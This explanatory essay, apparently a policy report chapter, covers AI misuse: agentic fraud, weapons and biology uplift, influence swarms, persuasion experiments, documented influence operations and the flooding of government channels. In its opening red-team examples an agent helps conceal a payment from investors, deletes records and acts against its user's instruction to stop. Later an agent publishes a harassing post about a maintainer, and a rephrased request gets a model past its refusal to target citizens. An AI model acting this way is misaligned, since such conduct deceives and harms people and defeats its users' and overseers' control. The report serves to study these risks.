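Agents can also help with fraud by someone who already has access to the money. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. Marcus asked it to tell investors that they would share $180,000. The files showed a $35,000 payment to Marcus, and a lawyer had told him not to send out a figure without her approval. GPT-5.5 sent notices to all 11 investors anyway. When one of them questioned the amount, it drafted a reply that left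 out the payment, and it later deleted the payment from the list of assets because Marcus called the entry outdated. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

A chatbot could have drafted the same letters, but Marcus would have had to send them and alter the records himself. However, an agent with access to the files has a better chance of noticing a fraud than a chatbot, which would probably never have seen the lawyer's note. In another run, GPT-5.5 did notice the fraud, then leaked the facts to the lawyer and warned the investors, although Marcus had told it to stop acting. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures like these, so their examples can't show how often agents help with fraud in ordinary use.

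### The attack on a software maintainer

An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, for rejecting its code. Shambaugh had turned down the agent's proposed change in February 2026 because the project requires the involvement of a person who understands the code. Willison (2026) points out in *12th February 2026* that maintainers had also labelled the task a "good first issue".

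Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then went through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for his personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words. The post accused him of prejudice and presented invented details as facts. A chatbot could have written the same post, but a person would have had to ask for it, supply the research and put it online.

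It is uncertain whether anyone asked for this attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that a typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down" and a description of the agent as a programming god, but also an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh notes that the file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

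The agent's activity records show 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack published eight hours in. Partly for this reason, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and noting that people had posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

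The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the agent later apologised. Shambaugh called it "ineffectual" in his first post but later described this kind of harassment as effective. He was unusually well prepared. He had recognised that the author was an agent, had removed his personal information from data brokers, and had hours that day to write a reply. He doubts that the next thousand people targeted will be ready.

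### If the target were an election worker or a judge

Most public officials would find it harder to respond as Shambaugh did. A judge usually can't discuss a pending case, so a false accusation about it might stand unanswered for months. A reporter can answer, but may lose a source who searches for the reporter's name and finds the accusation first. An election worker who takes the job for a few days a year can decide not to come back.

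Intimidation of this kind can work even if nobody believes the accusations. Suppose a county needs 300 poll workers and has 330. If an agent writes a personal attack on each of them and one in ten quits, the county has only 297 left. Shambaugh also worries about blackmail, in which an agent links someone's old accounts, discovers an affair and demands $10,000. He thinks many people would pay to stop even a false accusation.

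One tool for finding such targets already exists. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties used AI to build a search engine for leaked personal data, filled it with tens of millions of records, and published it so that anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says one person built the whole platform. The platform didn't contact or threaten anyone, but an agent could use records like these to do so.

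Governments intimidate people too. In a case that Anthropic links to Chinese local security services, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring.

Threats from anonymous agents may be hard to punish. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh argues that tracing such an agent to its owner is impossible in practice. Police with a court order could probably get further than a volunteer, but the operator in this case was not identified by name or location and kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

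An agent that can talk on the phone could also make false emergency calls. A chatbot can write the script, but a dispatcher asks questions, and the caller has to give believable answers. One such call might send armed police to a judge's home, and many at once could delay help for everyone else. In a standard model of a queue, with one dispatcher who can handle μ calls an hour and λ calls arriving at random, the average wait for an answer is

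λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) hours.

If a dispatcher can handle 20 calls an hour and receives five, callers wait one minute on average. Ten false calls an hour would triple the number of calls but increase the average wait ninefold, to nine minutes.

AI companies cannot easily measure how often AI is used to make false emergency calls. None of Anthropic's seven categories of misuse specifically covers such calls, and a company whose model wrote the caller's words might never learn where the call went. Emergency services could provide better evidence if they recorded which false calls used synthetic voices.

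### Weapons software and laboratory work

Some groups have used agents to write software for weapons. One in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude Code, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. In Russia, freelancers used Claude Code on a swarm of attack drones meant to select targets, including people, without a human decision. They loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm in simulation.

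These groups already had hardware and knew how to use it, so the agents mainly saved them the cost of hiring programmers. The usual fear about biological weapons is that AI could help people who lack the relevant training.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

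That is a difference of one person, and the trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning it that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In an analysis they devised afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both no effect and some harm. Multiplying 1.4 across the tasks would overstate the effect, because the same analysis gives only about 1.3 for the core sequence as a whole. But the AI group did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

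Over time, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it.

All of this concerns AI that gives advice, but an agent could also do the computer work and operate some of the machines. Bengio and colleagues note that agents can now run specialised biological software for people who lack the skill to use it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight leading models as agents on practical biology tasks, including programming a laboratory robot, and found that agents matched or exceeded the human experts. In a study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices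 with only the internet. Hong and colleagues estimated a far smaller benefit at the laboratory bench, but they warn against using their result to predict the worst case or the effect of AI with added tools.

Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but the company says it can't give the same assurance about its current models. It has therefore put stronger restrictions on what recent models will answer.

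The company also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support weapons development. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. In another, safety filters limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

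Neither the trial nor Anthropic's assessment shows how much agents would help. The trial is more than a year old and tested advice to beginners. Anthropic's assessment covers newer models but doesn't measure the danger it couldn't rule out, and someone who gets a grant application in an hour still has months of laboratory work to do. A better trial would compare people using current agents and laboratory machines with people using the same machines without AI, and would include trained biologists as well as novices. If about 6% of novices still succeeded without AI, the trial would need roughly 350 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

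## Fabricated public opinion

An influence operation can work by changing what people believe about everyone else, whereas a fraudster has to deceive particular victims. The 5,000 invented letters about the café's tables would have misled one clerk. If the invented residents had joined the neighbourhood's online forum instead, they could have misled the real residents about what their neighbours wanted.

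### How a minority can look like a majority

Suppose the forum has 1,000 members who post equally often, and 400 favour the tables while 600 oppose them. An operator who adds 201 invented supporters makes the supporters appear to be the majority. If each invented supporter posts five times as often as a real member, 41 are enough to produce a majority of the posts.

More generally, let N be the number of real members, p the share in favour, x the number of invented supporters, and k how many times as visible each of these is as a real member. The minority looks like a majority when

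p × N + k × x > (1 − p) × N, or x > (1 − 2p) × N / k

In many forums, most members only read. If just 100 of a forum's 1,000 members post, and their opinions split the same way as those of the full membership, five fake supporters who each post five times as often as the others can be enough to distort the apparent balance of opinion. But if the platform shows the fake posts to hardly anyone, each fake account has very little effect, and the operator needs thousands of them.

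The result is a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. Independence matters because agreement is much better evidence when people have reached their views separately. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n opinions are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. A thousand opinions carry as much information as a thousand independent ones if ρ is 0, about ten if it is 0.1, and one if it is 1, as it is when a single operator wrote them all. A resident who treats 41 invented supporters as 41 separate judgments gives them far too much weight.

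### What separates a swarm from a botnet

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents could fabricate a public consensus much more convincingly than earlier software. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. These agents need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

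A botnet, or network of automated accounts, mostly boosts a message by repeating it on a fixed schedule. Platforms can catch it because the accounts behave too similarly to be independent. In a local forum's debate about tables at a café, a botnet might post "We want the tables!" 200 times at nine in the morning. A swarm of AI agents could instead include a fictional retired teacher who complained about the bins in March, recommended a plumber in April, and mentioned only in June that the tables would be nice. Another persona could oppose the tables at first, then pretend to be persuaded by the teacher.

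The agents could also learn from how members respond. If replies about wheelchair access won over more members than replies about tourism, every persona could bring up wheelchair access in its own words. Schroeder and colleagues think that, with enough feedback, a swarm might run millions of such comparisons.

Before joining a community, agents could map who talks to whom and what the members believe. They could then tell groups within it, such as cyclists and shopkeepers, different stories about the same proposal, which would make it harder for those groups to agree.

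A swarm could also harass people. Only one agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer, in a single blog post. Thousands of personas adapting to his replies would have looked like widespread public anger. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the target of such a campaign may have left public life by the time investigators can distinguish it from real criticism.

Another possible target is the text that companies use to train AI models. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the sites are meant mainly for the programs that collect training data. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of medical training text with misinformation made a model's answers measurably more harmful.

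Operators may be able to get AI tools to repeat their claims without waiting for the next round of training. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published less than two weeks later, links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from it. The tools probably found the claims through web searches, since companies rarely train and release a model that quickly.

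The last harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is a general loss of trust. People who learn that many accounts are fake may stop believing real ones, accuse each other of being bots, or retreat into private groups. Some operators might therefore welcome being caught. At the extreme, a swarm could spread doubt about an electoral commission until voters accepted a postponed election.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, media and politicians respond. For example, platforms that depend on users' attention have a reason to step in before people leave, and distrust of anonymous posts could send readers back to professional journalists. Apart from the attempts to influence AI models, most of the argument is a projection from what agents can do. It also requires that the personas go undetected, that real members notice the apparent majority, and that it affects what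 they think or do, and any one of these steps could fail.

### People who use AI and people who lend it their names

A lot of AI-written political text doesn't add up to a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, distinguish four levels of automation:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | writes, translates and varies posts | run the operation and publish the posts |
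| Coordinated personas | helps many accounts keep distinct identities | direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive campaign | changes messages and targets in response to feedback, across many accounts | supervise less closely |
| Goal-revising swarm | also changes its intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | intervene little while the campaign sustains itself |

They regard the top level as speculative. Someone who uses a chatbot to run twenty fake accounts is running an AI-assisted operation, and so is a government office that uses AI to translate its propaganda.

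The table leaves out campaigns that use real people's accounts, which Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. A political app sends supporters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill, and AI writes a different post for each of them in a style that suits them. The supporter approves it with a couple of taps. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that LogiVote, a platform that writes comments for supporters to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Portugal and the country of Georgia.

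In the forum, this method makes people who already agree more visible. If each of the 400 real supporters posts more than one and a half times as often as each opponent, they look like a majority without any fake accounts. A rule that every account must belong to a real person would block the invented teacher but not these supporters.

Kunst and colleagues consider whether such apps could help ordinary people gain the kind of influence that elites already have. They could, and a supporter who posts a text she has read and agrees with isn't lying about her opinion. But her friends will think she chose to write it herself, and they can't see that 5,000 other people received the same instruction that morning. The same problem arises with the 900 residents who sent in a letter an agent had drafted for them.

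### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Agents can also try to change people's minds one at a time. Two large studies of political conversations with AI appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2025. Earlier research found that such conversations can shift voters' preferences and that supplying information is the most effective strategy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) builds on these findings and examines whether AI can be more persuasive than people who are very good at persuasion.

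The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, these conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

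| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the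 group.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and reply length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

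Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. An honest campaign therefore can't rely on the audience to reject an opponent's false claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

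Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

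An agent posing as a neighbour would have to give up much of this advantage, because a forum member who instantly answers with 300 words of statistics looks like a machine. Participants rated the slower AI as more human-like. A swarm of agents that each argue as well as a champion debater would still be formidable, but its strength would come from the number of agents and their persistence.

AI-generated messages may persuade people without being disguised as human. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But synthetic consensus depends on disguise, because nobody would count a labelled bot as a member of their community.

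### Voters who are not listening

The participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. Most voters ignore political messages from strangers. The effect on a whole electorate is roughly

share of voters who have the conversation × average shift in those who do

If a campaign contacts every voter and 1% of them stay for a full conversation, a 13-point shift among those people moves the average by 0.13 points. The shift that remained months later would move it by about 0.02 points. To move the average by one point on election day, almost 8% of the electorate would have to spend 15 minutes with the AI shortly before voting. A one-point shift on an agreement scale also doesn't equal a one-point change in vote share, since many people can become slightly more supportive of a policy without changing parties.

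Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, for content in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a less persuasive message that reaches millions can matter more than a more persuasive one that reaches hundreds. They also say that their results may not apply to people who would never sign up for such a conversation.

Still, there are ways to get people talking. Campaigns already hold two-way text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. The companies that run those chatbots already have an audience, which a covert operation would have to build from nothing. An operator could also attract people with something other than politics, such as companionship. Anthropic didn't report that the dating-app personas tried to influence anyone's vote, but a lonely man who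 writes to the same persona every evening listens to it more closely than he would to a campaign text.

### Operations that investigators have found

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. People ran both and used ChatGPT for part of the work.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operation's staff seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. The staff said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and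 Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested denying entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The same operation ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees, not AI, produced much of what the centre published. Their work made the centre convincing, and OpenAI called it the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years.

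OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads. None of the operations it had previously disrupted had reached that level. But the operators exaggerated their impact, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for. The category doesn't measure whether the operation changed anyone's opinion, because a politician who already dislikes Bandera's admirers can react to a fake event without changing their opinion.

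The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, made more use of AI for writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish and pitch their articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also posted comments on social media. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments, which drew little engagement, only Category 2.

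The same operators used the same AI for both jobs, but the articles did better because real publications already had readers. Two years earlier, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more text but doesn't solve the problem of getting it in front of people. AI may now help a little with reaching people too. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that such outlets would accept.

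Other recent operations spread less. One linked to Russia relied on an organisation called IBI, which publishes a "sovereignty index" that praises Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that most of the operation's posts got few views and that OpenAI put the operation at the low end of level three. OpenAI also found that operators in China had tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, but found no evidence that this effort spread meaningfully beyond their own accounts.

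None of these cases involved a swarm. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, because people supply local knowledge, credible accounts and judgment. They cite a state-backed campaign whose operators published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment.

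As with break-ins, this is only weakly reassuring, because AI companies see only the people who use their models. The Russian staff also made themselves easier to catch by having ChatGPT write their internal reports. Operators could avoid the companies' monitoring by switching to small models that run on ordinary computers. These models can already write short political posts in a persona's voice, although Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that their use in real coordinated campaigns is untested.

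English-language studies of AI and disinformation concentrate on events in the United States. Models write less well in many African languages, which makes a convincing swarm harder to build, but the tools for detecting one are weaker for the same reason. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly, but those who are online include many journalists, officials and politicians, who could mistake a synthetic consensus for national opinion and repeat it on the radio.

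### The midterms of 3 November 2026

The American midterms let researchers check the warnings against a large election. AI was most visible in advertising, where campaigns used it openly. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads. The project identified close to 300 AI-generated ads and more than $187 million in spending on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024.

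More than 90% of this money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, plotting inside a Trojan horse, but he won. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle thought such ads failed partly because they were absurd. A Dallas programmer told KPBS that all he remembered about them was thinking "this is so clearly fake."

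The ads may have affected votes even though the candidates who used them lost. Many polls had predicted the Democratic landslide, and a candidate who lost by eight points with AI ads might have lost by nine or seven without them. The ads are also poor evidence about swarms, because viewers knew they were watching an ad and often knew that AI had made it.

Foreign operations had trouble finding an audience. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Alethea, another research company, tracked the Russian state-backed operation Doppelgänger, which used botnet methods to target elections in the United States, Israel and France at the same time. The operation ran upwards of 50 fake accounts, and over 1,000 bots boosted its posts on X, which numbered more than 150,000. CNA reports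 no sign of the expected surge around election day. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found heightened tensions within political communities after the election, but no disruptive activity.

The largest estimate of fake activity comes from Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring. It examined about 274,000 posts on six races in five states. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that roughly one in nine of these posts showed signs of inauthentic activity, and that bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates in Georgia's race for governor. Cyabra has a commercial interest in finding bots, and it said real people ran some of the fake profiles.

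Hardly anyone seems to have seen these posts. Cyabra found that real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If this means that fake accounts' posts got the other 0.2%, and if one in nine posts on X was fake, then the average fake post got about a sixtieth as many views as a real one:

(0.002 / 0.111) / (0.998 / 0.889) ≈ 1/62

In the café's forum, that would make k about 1/60 for accounts that post as often as real members, so the operator would need more than 12,000 invented supporters instead of 201. Counts of fake posts, which tend to appear in headlines, can therefore greatly exaggerate how much of a synthetic consensus people see.

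But Cyabra looks for signs such as simultaneous posting and repeated talking points, which Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm to avoid. Its figures are therefore good evidence only about crude networks.

### Whether small effects settle the matter

Sceptics had predicted an outcome much like this. Their best-known evidence comes from Eady and colleagues (2023), who studied the Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 presidential election. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, have argued that fears about generative AI are overblown because it mainly increases the supply of misinformation, while demand limits its spread. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us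 About AI* takes a similar view of the midterms and adds that misinformation is concentrated in communities already inclined to believe it.

The argument that demand limits the influence of false stories is strong. If most readers of a false story already agreed with it, better writing won't win many new votes. Producing text was also never the hardest part of an influence campaign, so making it easier helps less than one might expect.

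The 2016 result is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of swarms. The Russian accounts broadcast to whoever followed them, and people had to operate them by hand. A swarm of AI agents would try to join communities that don't already share its views and stay for months. Whether that would work is unknown, but the 2016 result can't rule it out.

The Cato Institute also maintains that voters are "quite discerning", and the midterms show that they can recognise a bad AI ad. But participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. People remember the fakes they saw through, so they overestimate how discerning they are.

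The usual reply to the sceptics is that an operation can do damage without changing any votes. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. Once people know that fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the Internet Research Agency's aims included spreading distrust, so a study of opinions and turnout doesn't fully measure its success.

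This reply is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to refute. If operations deceive people when they go unnoticed and destroy trust when they are detected, every outcome seems to confirm the danger. Trust in the media and government was also falling before AI agents existed. The claim about trust therefore needs its own evidence, and the failure of fake accounts to change votes isn't evidence that they reduce trust.

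### What measurement would detect

Researchers would first need to estimate how many fake accounts they are missing. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method could help. Suppose that one team flags 300 accounts on a platform, a second team using a different method flags 200, and 60 accounts are on both lists. The estimated total is

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

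The two teams together have found only 440 of these accounts. The estimate assumes their methods are independent, but an account that fools one team is more likely to fool the other, so the real number is probably higher. Researchers should also weight the accounts by views, because few people saw the fake posts in the midterms.

Synthetic consensus should show up in surveys as a gap between a community's actual opinion and what its members believe it to be. To measure this gap, researchers could privately ask members what they think, then ask them to guess what the others think. If 40% favour a proposal but the average guess is 55%, something has distorted members' sense of what others think. A loud group of real supporters could cause the same gap, so researchers would have to compare the community with similar ones, or see whether the gap shrinks after the platform removes suspected accounts.

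Better still, a platform could hide suspected fake accounts from a random half of its users for several months, then ask both halves what they think the majority believes, whether they trust the vote count, and whether they still feel comfortable posting. This experiment would measure the harm without exposing anyone to new propaganda. It could also show whether candidates and reporters are less likely to stop posting when the accounts harassing them are hidden.

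The experiment would have to be very large to detect small effects. If about half of people trust the count, detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% probability requires roughly 1,600 people in each group, while detecting a difference of half a percentage point requires about 157,000. Platforms have enough users, but outside researchers can't run the experiment without their cooperation, and Saifuddin called researchers' dependence on the companies for data "problematic". Private messaging apps are even harder to study because fewer people can observe what spreads there.

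Trust changes slowly, so pollsters would also need to survey the same people for years, starting before a campaign begins. The coming French elections, which Doppelgänger has already targeted, would be a good place to start.

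## Flooded channels between citizens and government

Fake accounts on social media mislead people about what their neighbours think. Agents can also write directly to the government, through the channels it uses to hear from citizens. Like the planning clerk, the officials who run these channels rely on the effort that writing takes, but in different ways:

- Public comments: agencies invite comments on a proposed rule before adopting it. Few people read draft rules, so staff can usually read everything that arrives.
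- Letters to legislators: a letter suggests that the writer cares a lot. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, explain that legislators have good reason to respond most to people with strong views, and use their mail to find out who those people are.
- Records requests: anyone can ask an agency for documents, but most people wouldn't know which ones to ask for.
- Benefit appeals: the rules are hard to understand, so many people who are refused a benefit give up.
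- Court filings: a complaint has to follow legal conventions that most people need a lawyer to get right.
- Opinion surveys: each answer takes a few minutes of somebody's time, so pollsters assume that a thousand answers came from a thousand people.

### Falling behind and misreading the public

When AI agents remove the effort of contacting government, officials may be unable to keep up with the volume, and they may no longer be able to tell what the public wants. Either problem can occur without the other. A records office can have a years-long backlog without misjudging public opinion, because it doesn't use records requests to measure opinion. A legislator can clear 10,000 emails by deleting them in a second and still be wrong about what voters want.

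Officials can misread the public even when every letter they receive is sincere. Suppose a council plans to close a bus route that 200 residents depend on, and the closure would free up parking that 2,000 drivers would mildly prefer to have. If a letter takes an evening to write, 100 passengers and 20 drivers write one, and the councillors correctly conclude that the closure would hurt some people badly. If AI agents write the letters on request, 180 passengers and 1,200 drivers send one, and the councillors can no longer tell that the passengers care far more.

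Even before agents, letters were an imperfect guide to how much people cared, because a passenger who works nights, for example, may not have had time to write. An agent makes it easier for her to be heard, but because writing now takes so little effort, the council can't tell as easily how much she cares.

### Government as a feedback loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) treats these problems as part of a wider threat to government. It models government as a three-stage loop. In the input stage, citizens vote, comment, sue and petition. In the processing stage, institutions turn this input into decisions. In the feedback stage, institutions publish the decisions and the reasons for them, which citizens use to decide what to contest or ask for next. The loop works only if input affects decisions and people can understand the results.

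The paper describes seven ways in which AI could weaken this loop:

| Threat | What it affects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | public debate | many people rely on a few similar models, so debate draws on a narrower range of ideas |
| Belief reinforcement | public debate | assistants adapt to their users and agree with them, so people revise their views less |
| Congested bureaucracy | processing | cheap submissions exceed what staff can read and decide |
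| Epistemic flood | processing | plausible content costs much less to produce than to check and correct |
| Unauditable authority | accountability | people can't inspect or contest decisions made with AI |
| Normative centralization | accountability | governments that buy a model also import its developer's values |
| Power concentration | the whole loop | governments depend less on citizens' work and cooperation, so they have less reason to respond to them |

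Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven are already visible to some degree. But their paper is mostly theory supported by examples, and it doesn't measure how common any of the seven is.

After the 2020 presidential election, activists without advanced technology sent local election offices so many records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI lets one person do this with submissions that are all different and plausible. Agencies are often legally required to process each one. Honest senders also have a reason to send more, because anyone who thinks others are sending ten letters will want to send ten as well. Everyone then waits longer without getting more attention.

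Safeguards wouldn't prevent this flooding, since a model has no reason to refuse to write an honest letter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry most about how agencies will respond. Agencies might add complicated forms, charge for faster handling, or stop answering whole categories of requests.

A flood of false claims makes more work for the people who have to establish what is true. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received robocalls in which a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The calls were cheap to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states. If a false claim takes a minute to produce and two hours to check, one person can keep 120 checkers busy. Officials then have to get the correction to the public through the same crowded channels.

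That arithmetic holds only if officials check everything. They can safely ignore a rumour that nobody reads, and hardly anyone saw the fake posts that researchers counted in the 2026 midterms. But a benefits office has to read every appeal.

### How a small increase causes a long delay

Suppose an office can handle μ = 100 cases a day on average, and λ cases a day arrive at random. In the queue model from the example of false emergency calls, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, including the work on it, is

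T = 1 / (μ − λ) days.

With 80 arrivals a day, T is 1/20 of a day. With 95, it is 1/5 of a day, four times as long, although arrivals are only 19% higher. The increase is so steep because the office uses its spare capacity to catch up after busy periods, and that capacity has fallen from 20 cases a day to five.

With 120 arrivals a day, the office's backlog grows by 20 cases a day and reaches 5,000 after 250 working days. A new case then waits 50 working days for its turn.

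Longer submissions have a similar effect. If arrivals stay at 80 a day but each case takes 20% longer to handle, the office's capacity falls to about 83 cases a day and the average time from submission to completion becomes six times as long. The same changes would have much less effect on an office with plenty of spare capacity. If arrivals rose from 40 to 55 a day, for example, the average time would increase by only a third. A percentage increase in filings is therefore weak evidence of harm unless we also know how close the office was to its limit.

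### Comments, letters and surveys

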